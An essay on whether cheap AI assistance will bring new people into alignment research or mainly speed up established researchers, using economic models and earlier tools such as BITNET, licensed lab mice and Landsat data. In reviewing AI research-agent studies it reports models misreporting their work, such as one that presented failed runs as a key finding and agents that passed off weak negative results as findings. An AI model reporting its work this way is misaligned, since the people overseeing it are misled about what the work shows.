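# Will cheap AI assistance enlarge the alignment research workforce or only accelerate incumbents?

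## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is the largest part of technical AI safety, but few people do it. They study, for example, why AI models deceive or flatter their users, how cleverly worded prompts can get a model to give dangerous help, and what kinds of training reduce such behaviour.

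Many people in alignment research think the field has too few researchers. Until recently, newcomers had to be fairly good programmers, because most projects need a lot of code before they yield any result. AI tools now write much of that code cheaply. These tools may draw more people into the field, mostly speed up those already in it, or do the work of both newcomers and veterans. The outcome matters to funders because money for training newcomers competes with money for computing time.

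### What a project consists of

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field's work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has settled what counts as success. Conceptual research means working out what counts as success and how to measure it. Direct work, which is closer to engineering, makes a particular system better aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.

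An empirical project has roughly seven steps. Suppose a researcher wonders whether training that stops a model from lying in short answers also stops it from lying in long conversations. Choosing that question is the first step. The researcher then designs an experiment, which means choosing a model, a training method, a benchmark (a standard test that produces a score), and something to compare the result with. The next two steps are writing the code and running it, often on rented processors. The researcher then interprets the results, which includes noticing when a striking one comes from a bug. The last two steps are writing a paper and responding to reviewers' criticisms. Few projects go through these steps once and in order, because an odd result sends the researcher back to the design or to a different question.

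### Which steps AI assistance now covers

AI assistance is strongest at coding and running experiments, and weaker at choosing, designing and interpreting them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six leading models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, using the standard Epoch applies to its own employees. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading list. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*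 (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November and again found none that met the employee standard.

Epoch's tasks are not alignment projects, but the same split appears in tests on machine-learning research, which uses much the same methods as alignment research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors then refereed the agents' work. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the referees firmly rejected both results, with scores of one and two out of six. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers caught many of these faults along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers make a small sample, and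 the referees knew that an AI had written the work, but such low scores make it unlikely that bias changed the verdict.

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) scored an AI agent on separate steps of research. For 152 prominent papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they measured how much of each human decision the agent reproduced from the same starting material, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's best idea per paper averaged 0.29, its experiment designs 0.36 and its written papers 0.65. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by late 2026, because its training data ended before the papers appeared. The scores measure resemblance to the human decisions and only loosely measure quality, since an idea that differs from the human one may be just as good. Perhaps more telling, 78% of the agent's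 ideas combined elements of the papers it had been reading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour inside the company. OpenAI now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Even in engineering, the agents' performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

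In alignment work, whether researchers can delegate a task to AI often depends on whether it comes with a score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that researchers can delegate problems where an easily checked number measures progress, such as making a model resist attempts to trick it. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Cotton-Barratt counts designing such measures as conceptual work, and often the hardest part of an empirical project. Researchers call the underlying skill research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and tell good results from bad ones.

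The term "cheap" also needs care, because a low price per task does not put newcomers and well-funded teams on an equal footing. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 of model usage, and neither agent spent half of it. A small grant would cover that. But Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. Hardly anyone outside a large company can match that spending.

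### Who counts, and what "enlarging the workforce" means

Incumbents are people who already have a record of work in a field before a given tool arrives. Entrants are people making their first contribution to the field, whether or not they have worked in another. An entrant may therefore be an experienced researcher, such as a fifty-year-old physicist who publishes a first alignment paper. Such entrants are common. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three-quarters of authors new to the computer science section of arXiv, a preprint server, had already published elsewhere.

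Participation is the number of people who contribute to a field in a given period. Concentration is the share of output, attention or reward that goes to the most productive or best-known contributors. A common measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone produces the same amount and approaches 1 when one person produces everything.

People who say that AI will enlarge the alignment workforce can mean four different things:

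- More people try. They start projects, post results or submit papers, whatever becomes of them.
- More people produce work that reviewers or other researchers accept.
- More people stay for years. Li and colleagues measure this by checking whether first-time authors publish again in the three years after their first paper.
- More people hold paid jobs in the field.

One of these can easily rise without the others. For example, a field could receive three times as many submissions as before without employing anyone new. A tool that writes code and prose will almost certainly raise the number of people who try. Acceptance also depends on how much work reviewers can read and how good the submissions are. Whether people stay depends heavily on mentors and income, and the number of jobs depends on budgets and on experienced people with time to manage new staff.

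### Why total output cannot settle the question

A simple identity connects people and output:

total output = number of contributors × output per contributor

It holds by definition, provided co-authors share the credit for joint work. If four people write a paper, each gets a quarter of the credit, because giving each of them a full paper would count the same work four times. The two ways of counting can show opposite trends. Li and colleagues compared 2010–2012 with 2023–2025 and found that the average computer scientist's name appeared on 53% more papers a year. But teams had grown by 80%, so output per person, with credit shared, had fallen by 15%.

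The identity also splits growth into two parts. If *P* is the number of papers, *A* the number of authors and *Q* the average output per author, then *P* = *A* × *Q*, and between any two years

log(*P*₂/*P*₁) = log(*A*₂/*A*₁) + log(*Q*₂/*Q*₁).

Dividing each term on the right by the term on the left gives the shares of growth that come from more people and from more output per person.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each write one paper a year. Some time after an AI tool becomes available, the field produces 200 papers a year. Here are three ways that could happen.

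| | Contributors | Papers per incumbent | Papers per entrant | Average | Total | Incumbents' share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the people | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 50% | 0 |
| Twice the output each | 100 | 2 | – | 2 | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Weak entrants, faster incumbents | 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 200 | 80% | 0.3 |

The total is the same in every row. Headcount distinguishes the field where nobody new arrived, but not the other two, which have the same total, headcount and average output. Under the formula above, all the growth in both comes from having more people. Yet in one, newcomers are as productive as veterans, while in the other, the veterans have become 60% more productive and write four-fifths of the papers. To tell these two fields apart, we have to follow the same people over time.

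Something close to the table's last row has happened in computer science. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of authors on arXiv nearly doubled while average output stayed at about half a paper per author a year. But Li and colleagues found that authors active in both years raised their output by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers, while new entrants averaged 0.33. Their data do not show how much of this AI caused, since the field was booming anyway.

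Counting papers is also a crude way to measure output, because a result that changes how companies train their models counts the same as a duplicate of last year's work. If AI makes weak papers easy to write, the number of papers can double while useful output barely increases.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that AI enlarges the workforce. On this view, engineering was the main barrier and coding agents have lowered it, so a philosopher or biologist with a good question can now run the experiment without first spending a year learning to program. If this is right, entrants should produce a growing share of accepted work, and a fair number of them should still be working in the field some years later.

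The opposing view is that AI mainly accelerates incumbents. Once code is easy to produce, research taste is still scarce, and incumbents have more of it. They also have computing budgets and a reputation that gets their work read. Agents also replace the well-defined tasks of a few days that a senior researcher might once have given to a junior one, who learned the trade by doing them. OpenAI says its automated intern can do tasks of this kind. Evidence for this view would be a widening gap between incumbents and entrants, rising concentration and fewer junior posts.

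Another possibility is that AI replaces the labour of both. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments on their own with 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods outperformed the humans', and starting the agents off with human ideas did not help them. The study covered only failures that public benchmarks already measure, which are the easiest for an agent to work on. If the result extends to harder problems, the identity still holds but is no longer informative. Fifty people with four papers each also make 200 papers, but "output per contributor" then mostly measures how many agents each person can afford to run.

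The answer may differ by type of work. Agents could take over tasks whose results can be scored, while people remain the bottleneck in conceptual research. More people could also try alignment research even as the number of jobs shrinks.

### The kinds of evidence

With an economic model, we can assume which tasks AI does and who is good at the rest, then work out who gains. This can show what would have to be true for each answer to hold. The history of earlier tools, such as free software libraries and cheap recording equipment, shows what happened when other fields became easier to enter, though none of those tools could design an experiment.

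Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate what a tool does to a person's work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that tests AI systems, researchers randomly assigned participants a newer or an older model and asked them all to make the same training code run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Such an experiment cannot show whether anyone takes up research or leaves it. Comparing AI with no AI has also become harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

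Publishing records cover hundreds of thousands of people and show who entered, how much they produced and whether they stayed, but rarely show why. Data from software and creative markets also show whether anyone wanted what the new producers made, which paper counts do not. Trials of AI systems on alignment problems show how much of the work AI can do without people, though so far mostly on tasks with a score. Only the field's own hiring and training figures count alignment researchers directly, and those numbers are small. Forecasts record what informed people expect AI to add to safety research, but their accuracy depends on assumptions about uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output.

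## Economic models of who gains when research gets cheaper

Economists disagree about who gains when part of research becomes cheap, largely because they make different assumptions about what was holding newcomers back. Some think newcomers know too little, others that they lack one particular skill, and others that too few experienced people have time to help them.

### The cost of learning enough to contribute

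Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from the fact that knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn than the last before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. As a result, each can do less alone and relies more on teams. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) notes that teams have become the dominant producers of scientific knowledge.

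If learning is the barrier, a tool that shortens it should bring people in. A sketch much simpler than Jones's own model shows why. Suppose someone looks *T* years ahead and would need *L* of those years to learn the field. A year of research is worth *v* to them, and a year in their present job is worth *w*. Moving pays if

*v* × (*T* − *L*) > *w* × *T*.

A software engineer who looks ten years ahead and values research 25% above their present job would accept up to two years of learning to switch. If AI cuts the learning from two and a half years to one and a half, the engineer switches. Incumbents have already done their learning, so they gain nothing from the cut. Of the models here, this one favors newcomers the most.

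The optimistic reading depends on AI replacing learning, and AI may only make it easier to look things up. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists the burden of knowledge among the barriers AI could lower, by making existing knowledge easier to navigate. But a newcomer can find the right paper quickly and still not know whether its result would hold up on another benchmark. Alignment research looks like a fairly good case for the optimistic reading, since the field is young and much of what newcomers had to learn was programming. Still, the burden can grow again if AI multiplies the number of papers, because newcomers then have more to read before they can tell what is new.

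The same paper suggests that AI could let smaller teams do work that once needed larger ones. This would help output, but its effect on participation is unclear. If one person with AI can do work that used to take three specialists, the field needs three times as many projects to occupy the same number of people.

### Research as a chain of stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. In their model,

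new ideas per period = *ω* × *A* × *S*, with *ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*.

Here *A* is the stock of existing ideas, *S* is the number of scientists, and the four Greek letters on the right are productivity at each stage, in order. If AI doubles a team's productivity in both design and testing, *ω* quadruples. If the team also gets half as good at finding questions, because running an experiment now takes less effort than deciding whether to run it, *ω* only doubles.

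In Agrawal and colleagues' formula, doubling the productivity of testing doubles output however bad the team is at finding questions, so a weak stage limits gains less than their word "bottleneck" suggests. Bottlenecks limit gains more when the stages take up time one after another. If coding and running experiments fill half of a project's time, and AI reduces that half to nothing, the team finishes projects only twice as fast. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) accordingly makes the gain from AI depend on the share of research tasks it performs and the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as on how productive it is at those tasks. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar calculation by another economist, Chad Jones, in which infinite automation of all cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%.

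In the four-stage model, each team has just enough scientists to run all the tests its ideas might call for. Better design and testing therefore shrink the team, while better questions and ideas raise its output without changing its size. Since AI is currently strongest at coding and running experiments, the model points towards smaller alignment teams. The field could still grow if more teams formed, but the model does not cover team formation.

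### Opening tasks and closing them

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) adds two models of who does which task. In the first, using AI takes special training. "AI-expert" scientists have both this training and knowledge of their field, while "ordinary" scientists have only the field knowledge. As AI improves, it becomes useful for more tasks, and the experts take these over from ordinary scientists. The experts' pay rises relative to that of ordinary scientists, who recover only part of their loss through the general rise in productivity. Training more experts narrows the pay gap and makes each improvement in AI more valuable, because more people can apply it.

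This would favour newcomers if they were the ones who used AI well. But the experts in the model also know their field, which newcomers usually don't. The scarcity of AI skills also matters less in alignment research, whose subject is AI.

The second model is closer to alignment research. In it, everyone has AI, and people differ in their other skills. AI opens a task to more people when it reduces the need for narrow technical expertise, so that someone with general analytical skills can do it. It closes a task when it mostly helps people who already have a rare skill, which raises the bar for everyone else. Agrawal and colleagues suggest data analysis in the social sciences as an example of opening and theoretical physics as an example of closing, because AI tools in physics might help only people who can already formulate good hypotheses. Both examples are conjectures, and the economists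 have not estimated either effect.

A tool can do both at once. In alignment research, coding agents have plausibly opened the running of experiments, while choosing and interpreting them may have become more dependent on a few experts. In the model, total productivity suffers most from tasks that hardly anyone can do, whereas inequality rises when people crowd into a few tasks. Agrawal and colleagues measure the first with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any task is nearly empty, and the second with entropy, which falls as people bunch together. Here is a made-up field of 100 researchers:

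| | Choosing questions | Designing | Running | Interpreting | Geometric mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.39 |
| Hardly anyone interprets | 19 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 13 | 1.09 |
| Most people choose questions | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 0.94 |

The field is more productive and more unequal in the third row than in the second. A training programme that aimed only to raise output might therefore be right to teach people how to interpret results, even if this left most of the rewards with a small group.

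Making one stage of research easier can also create jobs at the next. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli (2024) of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. The study found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. For alignment research, the equivalent would be growing demand for people who can tell whether an agent's result is real.

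### Who helps whom

All of these models say little about the time experienced people spend helping others. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put that time at the centre. In their model, "workers" attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". A worker with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of all problems. Each request for help takes up *h* units of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, where one unit is the time a worker spends on a problem. So a solver can support *n* workers, where

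*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

If each request takes half a unit of a solver's time, the solver can support four workers who each solve half of their own problems, or eight who each solve three quarters. Each senior person can therefore support more juniors when the juniors are more capable.

AI's effect on this arrangement depends on whether it can work alone. A "co-pilot" that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without taking over their work. Autonomous AI, which also attempts problems itself, produces more in total but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can supervise many agents and step in where they fail. A supervisor earns *n* × (*z* − *z*_AI), where *z*_AI is the AI's knowledge and *n* is the number of agents. If *h* is 0.5 and *z*_AI is 0.85, *n* is about 13, so being able to solve one more problem in a hundred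 is worth about 13 times as much to a supervisor as to someone working alone.

How juniors fare depends largely on how capable the autonomous AI is. If it is about as capable as a junior, the best solvers switch to supervising agents. Some of the stronger juniors become solvers in their place, and the rest get help from people who know less than their old mentors did. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over their tasks. If the AI is as capable as a solver, it can help the weakest workers directly, so they gain along with the people at the top. The people sure to lose are those whose knowledge roughly matches the AI's. In alignment research, these might be competent engineers with two or three years' experience who are not yet in charge.

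The number of people in the model is fixed, so it shows who earns more but not who joins. Nobody in it learns anything either, which leaves out the main reason to take on a junior researcher. Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are always more problems worth attempting than people and agents to attempt them. If computing power is instead more plentiful than problems, everyone in the model who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. A key question is therefore whether alignment research has a shortage of good problems. Researchers could run endless experiments, but far fewer would change how anyone trains a model.

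Better AI can sometimes make experienced people's time more valuable even as it leaves them fewer problems to work on. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) study a setting in which AI agents try every problem first and pass their failures to a person, many of which the person can't solve either. Suppose, for illustration, that agents solve 60 problems out of 100 and a researcher can solve 10 of the remaining 40, a success rate of 25%. If a better agent solves 24 of those 40, including only four that the researcher could have solved, the researcher gets 16 problems and solves six, a success rate of 37.5%.

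The example also shows that a common measure of human value can mislead. The gap between agents alone and agents with a researcher has shrunk from 10 problems to six, yet each hour of the researcher's time produces more. This result depends on people and AI being bad at combining partial solutions. If they could combine them perfectly, the team could already have solved every problem that the better agent newly solves, and the value of human time would fall.

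### Small differences, large rewards

Who gets credit for research depends on more than who can do useful work. The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of superstars explains how small differences in quality can become large differences in reward. This requires that buyers prefer one excellent product to several mediocre ones, and that serving a large audience costs little more than serving a small one. Recorded music meets both conditions, so a slightly better singer can sell to nearly everyone and leave the runner-up with few listeners.

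Alignment research partly fits this model. Suppose one method removes 90% of a certain kind of deceptive behaviour and another removes 88%. A company that needs only one method will pick the first, and copying it costs almost nothing. AI strengthens this effect by lowering the cost of adapting the better method to new models and by letting its inventor follow up every promising extension before anyone else.

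But the first condition often fails in research. Ten independent replications of a worrying result are worth more than one excellent replication, and a monitor built on different principles can catch what the best monitor misses. When results complement each other like this, the tenth contributor still adds something useful. Rosen's model therefore explains who gets attention and reputation better than it explains whose work is useful.

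### Adding AI to people, or multiplying them

In a forum post about alignment research itself, Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, contrasts two assumptions that people in the field often leave unstated. As formulas they are

additive: *R* = *H* + *M*

multiplicative: *R* = *H* × *M*

where *R* is total research, *H* is what people contribute and *M* is what AI contributes. On the additive view, there is a certain amount of work to do and it does not matter who does it. On the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, so that better human understanding makes all of that work more useful.

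Suppose a field has 50 researchers who contribute one unit each, and *M* grows from 10 to 1,000. On the additive view, where *M* is added to the researchers' output, a 51st researcher adds one unit whatever the value of *M*. That is 1.7% of the total at first and 0.1% later, so a funder would do better to spend the money on computing time. On the multiplicative view, where *M* multiplies the researchers' output, the same person adds 10 units at first and 1,000 later, which is 2% of the total both times.

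That calculation overstates a junior's value by treating them as equal to everyone else. If *H* stands for the capacity to direct and check research, a new junior adds some capacity, *s*, but uses up some of other people's, *c*, so one more junior is worth (*s* − *c*) × *M*. In the first months *c* is probably larger than *s*, and powerful AI multiplies the loss. After a few years *s* may exceed *c*, and AI then multiplies the gain. The multiplicative model therefore supports training people before AI does most of the work much more than it supports recruiting them afterwards.

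One commenter on the post described language models as a multiplier of competence, "where some competence values are negative". The models helped only when the commenter almost knew the answer already, and so could recognise the wrong answers that usually came first. This is one person's experience, but it counts against the hopeful reading of the burden of knowledge, because AI does not shorten the learning if using it well takes nearly as much knowledge as doing without it.

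Another commenter doubted that supervision would be the bottleneck for long. They expected the limit to be whether anyone can safely use the most powerful models at all, and argued that work on overseeing those models would speed up every research topic at once. Someone replied that nobody can estimate how safe a model is without the basic research that the commenter wanted to put second, and the exchange ended without agreement.

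### Why a team might grow and then shrink

Multiplying *H* by *M* has an odd consequence: doubling both quadruples research. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, uses a more cautious version, in which doubling both only doubles output. A laboratory's output is

*C*^(1−*β*) × *X*^*β*

where *C* is the leader's judgment, *X* is the amount of execution (code, experiments, data collection) and *β*, between 0 and 1, is how much execution matters. AI makes execution cheaper, so the leader wants more of it. AI also does a growing share of it, so each unit needs fewer people. The first effect can win for a long time. Eventually the second takes over, unless enough tasks still need a person.

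Fourie's benchmark sets *β* at 0.6 and assumes that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would cost. With these values, the number of team members peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks. The middle column below applies Fourie's formula. The last column changes one assumption, so that the laboratory has a fixed budget, as it would with a grant.

| Share of tasks AI does | Members, if the laboratory expands whenever it pays | Members, on a fixed budget |
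|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 93% | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in how much funding they assume. In Fourie's model, cheaper research attracts enough extra spending to pay for a team more than six times as large. On a fixed budget, the team shrinks from the start because the laboratory spends part of its money on AI, and the savings are never quite enough to keep everyone on. Many alignment groups live on grants, so the last column may describe them better unless funders give more as research gets cheaper.

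Fourie forecasts that if nearly everyone in algebra and theoretical computer science adopts AI, teams in those fields will stop growing around 2027 or 2028. Team sizes through 2025 show no detectable effect yet. With the benchmark values, teams would eventually shrink in seven of the 30 fields, and artificial intelligence is not one of them. But Fourie sorted fields by how much physical work their papers involve. This is a poor guide to alignment research, because the tasks there that still need a person mostly require judgment.

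The model also holds the number of leaders fixed. A junior whom a laboratory no longer needs might start a one-person project with the same tools, in which case participation would not fall. But the junior would need their own judgment to do this, and Fourie notes that people may acquire it by doing the work that AI takes over.

### A mentor's week

Suppose a mentor has 20 hours a week to review other people's work. Each junior produces one result a week, which takes five hours to review, so the mentor can take four juniors. If AI doubles each junior's output but each result still takes five hours to review, each junior needs ten hours of review a week, and the mentor can take only two. If AI also halves the review time per result, the mentor can take four again.

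| | Results per junior | Review hours per result | Review hours per junior | Juniors | Reviewed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AI helps juniors | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| AI also helps the reviewer | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

In the second row the juniors are twice as productive, yet the group produces no more than before and half of its members have gone. The number of juniors is

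*n* = *T* / (*k* × *r*)

where *T* is the mentor's hours, *k* is results per junior and *r* is review hours per result. This is the same reasoning as in Ide and Talamàs, except that their workers attempt one problem at a time and AI here lets juniors attempt more. Participation grows only if *r* falls by a larger factor than *k* rises. For the mentor to take eight juniors who each produce two results a week, review would have to shrink to an hour and a quarter.

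A mentor might instead keep all four juniors and leave half of their results unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this temptation across the whole economy. The cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of verifying it stays high because experts are scarce and feedback is slow. Firms then tend to use unverified work and let hidden risks build up. This would be a bad way to make room for newcomers in alignment research, where an undetected mistake may lead a company to trust an unsafe model.

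A better solution is for juniors to do some of the checking. Suppose an agent's raw result takes the mentor five hours to review, but only two after a junior has rerun the experiment, looked for bugs and thrown out the obvious failures. The junior saves the mentor three hours per result without writing any of the code. Supervising the junior must take the mentor less time than that, which is easier if the junior has a background in statistics or experimental science than if they are a complete beginner.

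Training programmes could measure how many hours of experienced people's time it takes to get one sound result from a newcomer when both use AI, which is the quantity the models differ on. If AI fills the gaps in newcomers' knowledge, or opens the hard tasks to them, this number should fall quickly. If AI closes those tasks to them, the number should stay high or rise, and mentors should shift their hours from juniors to agents. On the additive view the number hardly matters, because AI will soon do most of the work regardless of how many people join the field or how productive they are. Programmes would also have to record how many results each newcomer produces. If checking time per result falls by a third but output per newcomer doubles, each newcomer needs more checking time in total, so mentors can't take on more people.

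## Earlier tools that lowered entry costs in science, software and the arts

The models differ on what keeps newcomers out, and evidence from earlier tools can partly test them. Each tool made one thing easier to get, such as email, laboratory mice or computing power, and left most of the work as hard as before. Several also created natural experiments, because some people got access before others for reasons largely unrelated to their own research. Economists could then compare the two groups to see who gained.

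### Email and middle-ranked universities

BITNET was an early academic network that let researchers send email and transfer files. The City University of New York and Yale joined in May 1981, and 225 institutions had joined by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used the different joining dates to test whether two universities wrote more papers together after both had joined. They collected 16,495 papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals and sorted 270 American universities into three equal tiers by research funding.

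Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, they became about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. The likelihood didn't change if only one of them joined, and joint work didn't rise in the years before joining, so BITNET is a plausible cause. The largest gain, 133%, was in pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university. Pairs of top universities showed no significant change.

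Only the middle tier published more in total, by about a quarter of a paper per university per year, and that result is statistically weak. The seven journals printed a fairly constant number of papers, so the study can show that middle-tier universities took a larger part in the field, but not that the field grew. Those universities also remained far behind the top tier, averaging 0.6 papers a year written with other institutions over the whole period, compared with 3.8 for the top tier.

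Agrawal and Goldfarb think the most likely explanation is a division of labour. Top universities had the grants and expensive equipment, and the network let them send data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. But those colleagues were rarely strangers. When a top university and a middle-tier one were within 100 kilometres of each other, like MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area, the effect was about eight times the average. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the co-authors had once worked at the same institution, most of them as professor and student or postdoc.

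Other changes were also widening participation at the time. Private companies contributed to none of the joint papers in 1981 and 12% in 1991, although they made up less than 1% of BITNET's members.

In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) studied patent records and found a similar dependence on contacts. After universities joined BITNET, inventors with links to those universities patented substantially more, mostly in newly formed teams, while corporate inventors without such links did not benefit.

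Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, studied individuals instead of universities, following 3,771 life scientists at 430 institutions over 25 years. BITNET had no significant effect on the average scientist's output, but it raised women's output by 13%. Scientists at institutions ranked 26th to 50th published 17% more and those at lower-ranked institutions 6% more, but those at the top 25 published no more than before.

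Journal quality rose by 11% at the top 25 institutions and nowhere else, whereas the number of papers rose at middle-ranked ones. Scientists in their first four years after a doctorate published in better journals, those nine to 14 years out published about 16% more papers, and the oldest did not benefit. The journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), used a smaller sample and did find a positive average effect. It again found larger gains for women and for scientists outside elite institutions.

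These studies provide little evidence about entrants. Ding and colleagues included only scientists who were already publishing, and dropped anyone who stopped for five years. BITNET mostly helped incumbents in weaker positions catch up a little in the quantity of their output. It did less for people at lower-ranked institutions. In electrical engineering the bottom third of universities gained nothing measurable, and in the life sciences only half of the institutions outside the top 50 had BITNET by 1990, whereas nearly all of the top 25 had it within five years. *Communication costs in science* (2024) studied a later network, NSFNET, and found that citations per paper rose by over 10% after institutions connected, largely because of gains at middle- and top-tier institutions.

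### Mice, satellite images and a games sensor

Email made it easier to work with other people. A study of laboratory mice examined what happens when a research material also becomes easier to get. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox mice, which let researchers switch a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. University scientists needed a costly licence and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that, according to the American Economic Association, replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

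In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) compared citations to the articles that introduced 130 engineered mice affected by the agreements with citations to the articles for 2,041 unaffected mice. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. After the agreements, citations for the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group.

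| Citations to the newly opened mice | Change |
|---|---|
| By senior authors who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +13% (not significant) |
| From institutions that had not cited it before | +27% |
| From institutions that had | +13% |
| In the 50 most-cited journals | +41% |

The increase in papers in leading journals suggests that the extra work was not mostly weak. It was also more varied, since the number of keywords new to research on a given mouse rose by 26%, while familiar keywords became no more common.

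Entry rose most for the mice that had been hardest to get. Scientists could already get Onco mice informally, although DuPont might object if they used them for applied work, while Cre-lox mice were hard to get at all. Citations by new senior authors rose by 65% for Cre-lox mice and 31% for Onco mice, though the sample had only 28 Cre-lox mice.

The finding about newcomers is weaker under a stricter test that includes a separate citation trend for the affected mice. In *Économie de la science*, lecture slides that discuss the study, Aghion (2016) reports that in this test the agreements added about 5.2 percentage points a year to the growth of citations by new senior authors, almost the same as the 4.6 points for previous users.

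"New" here also means new to working with a particular mouse. The senior author of a biology paper usually runs a laboratory, so most of these people were established biologists moving to a neighbouring topic. They are more like a physicist publishing a first alignment paper than a student trying to enter the field. They also did not displace the people who made the mice. In the published version of the study, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

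Making data free can also lower entry costs. NASA's Landsat satellites have the longest record of observing the Earth from space, but users had to pay for the images until 2008, when the US Geological Survey put them online for free. Downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied about 24,000 Landsat publications by more than 34,000 authors. They found that lower prices and looser sharing rules increased both the quantity and the quality of research. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately, and newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes. They may have had an advantage there, because local knowledge helps in deciding what to look for in an image.

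Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for a games console, made equipment cheaper and some specialist knowledge less necessary. Soon after it went on sale, hackers got it to work with ordinary computers, and the cost of motion sensing in research suddenly fell. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the cheap sensor partly replaced motion-sensing specialists in research teams and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part by working with generalists.

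The Kinect is probably the closest of these scientific cases to a coding agent. A psychologist who studies lying could enter alignment research in a similar way, with a partner who knows a little about both fields and an agent that writes the code. But the project would no longer need the programmer who might once have joined it, so the number of people in the field would stay the same while their backgrounds changed.

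### Cloud computing and unproven founders

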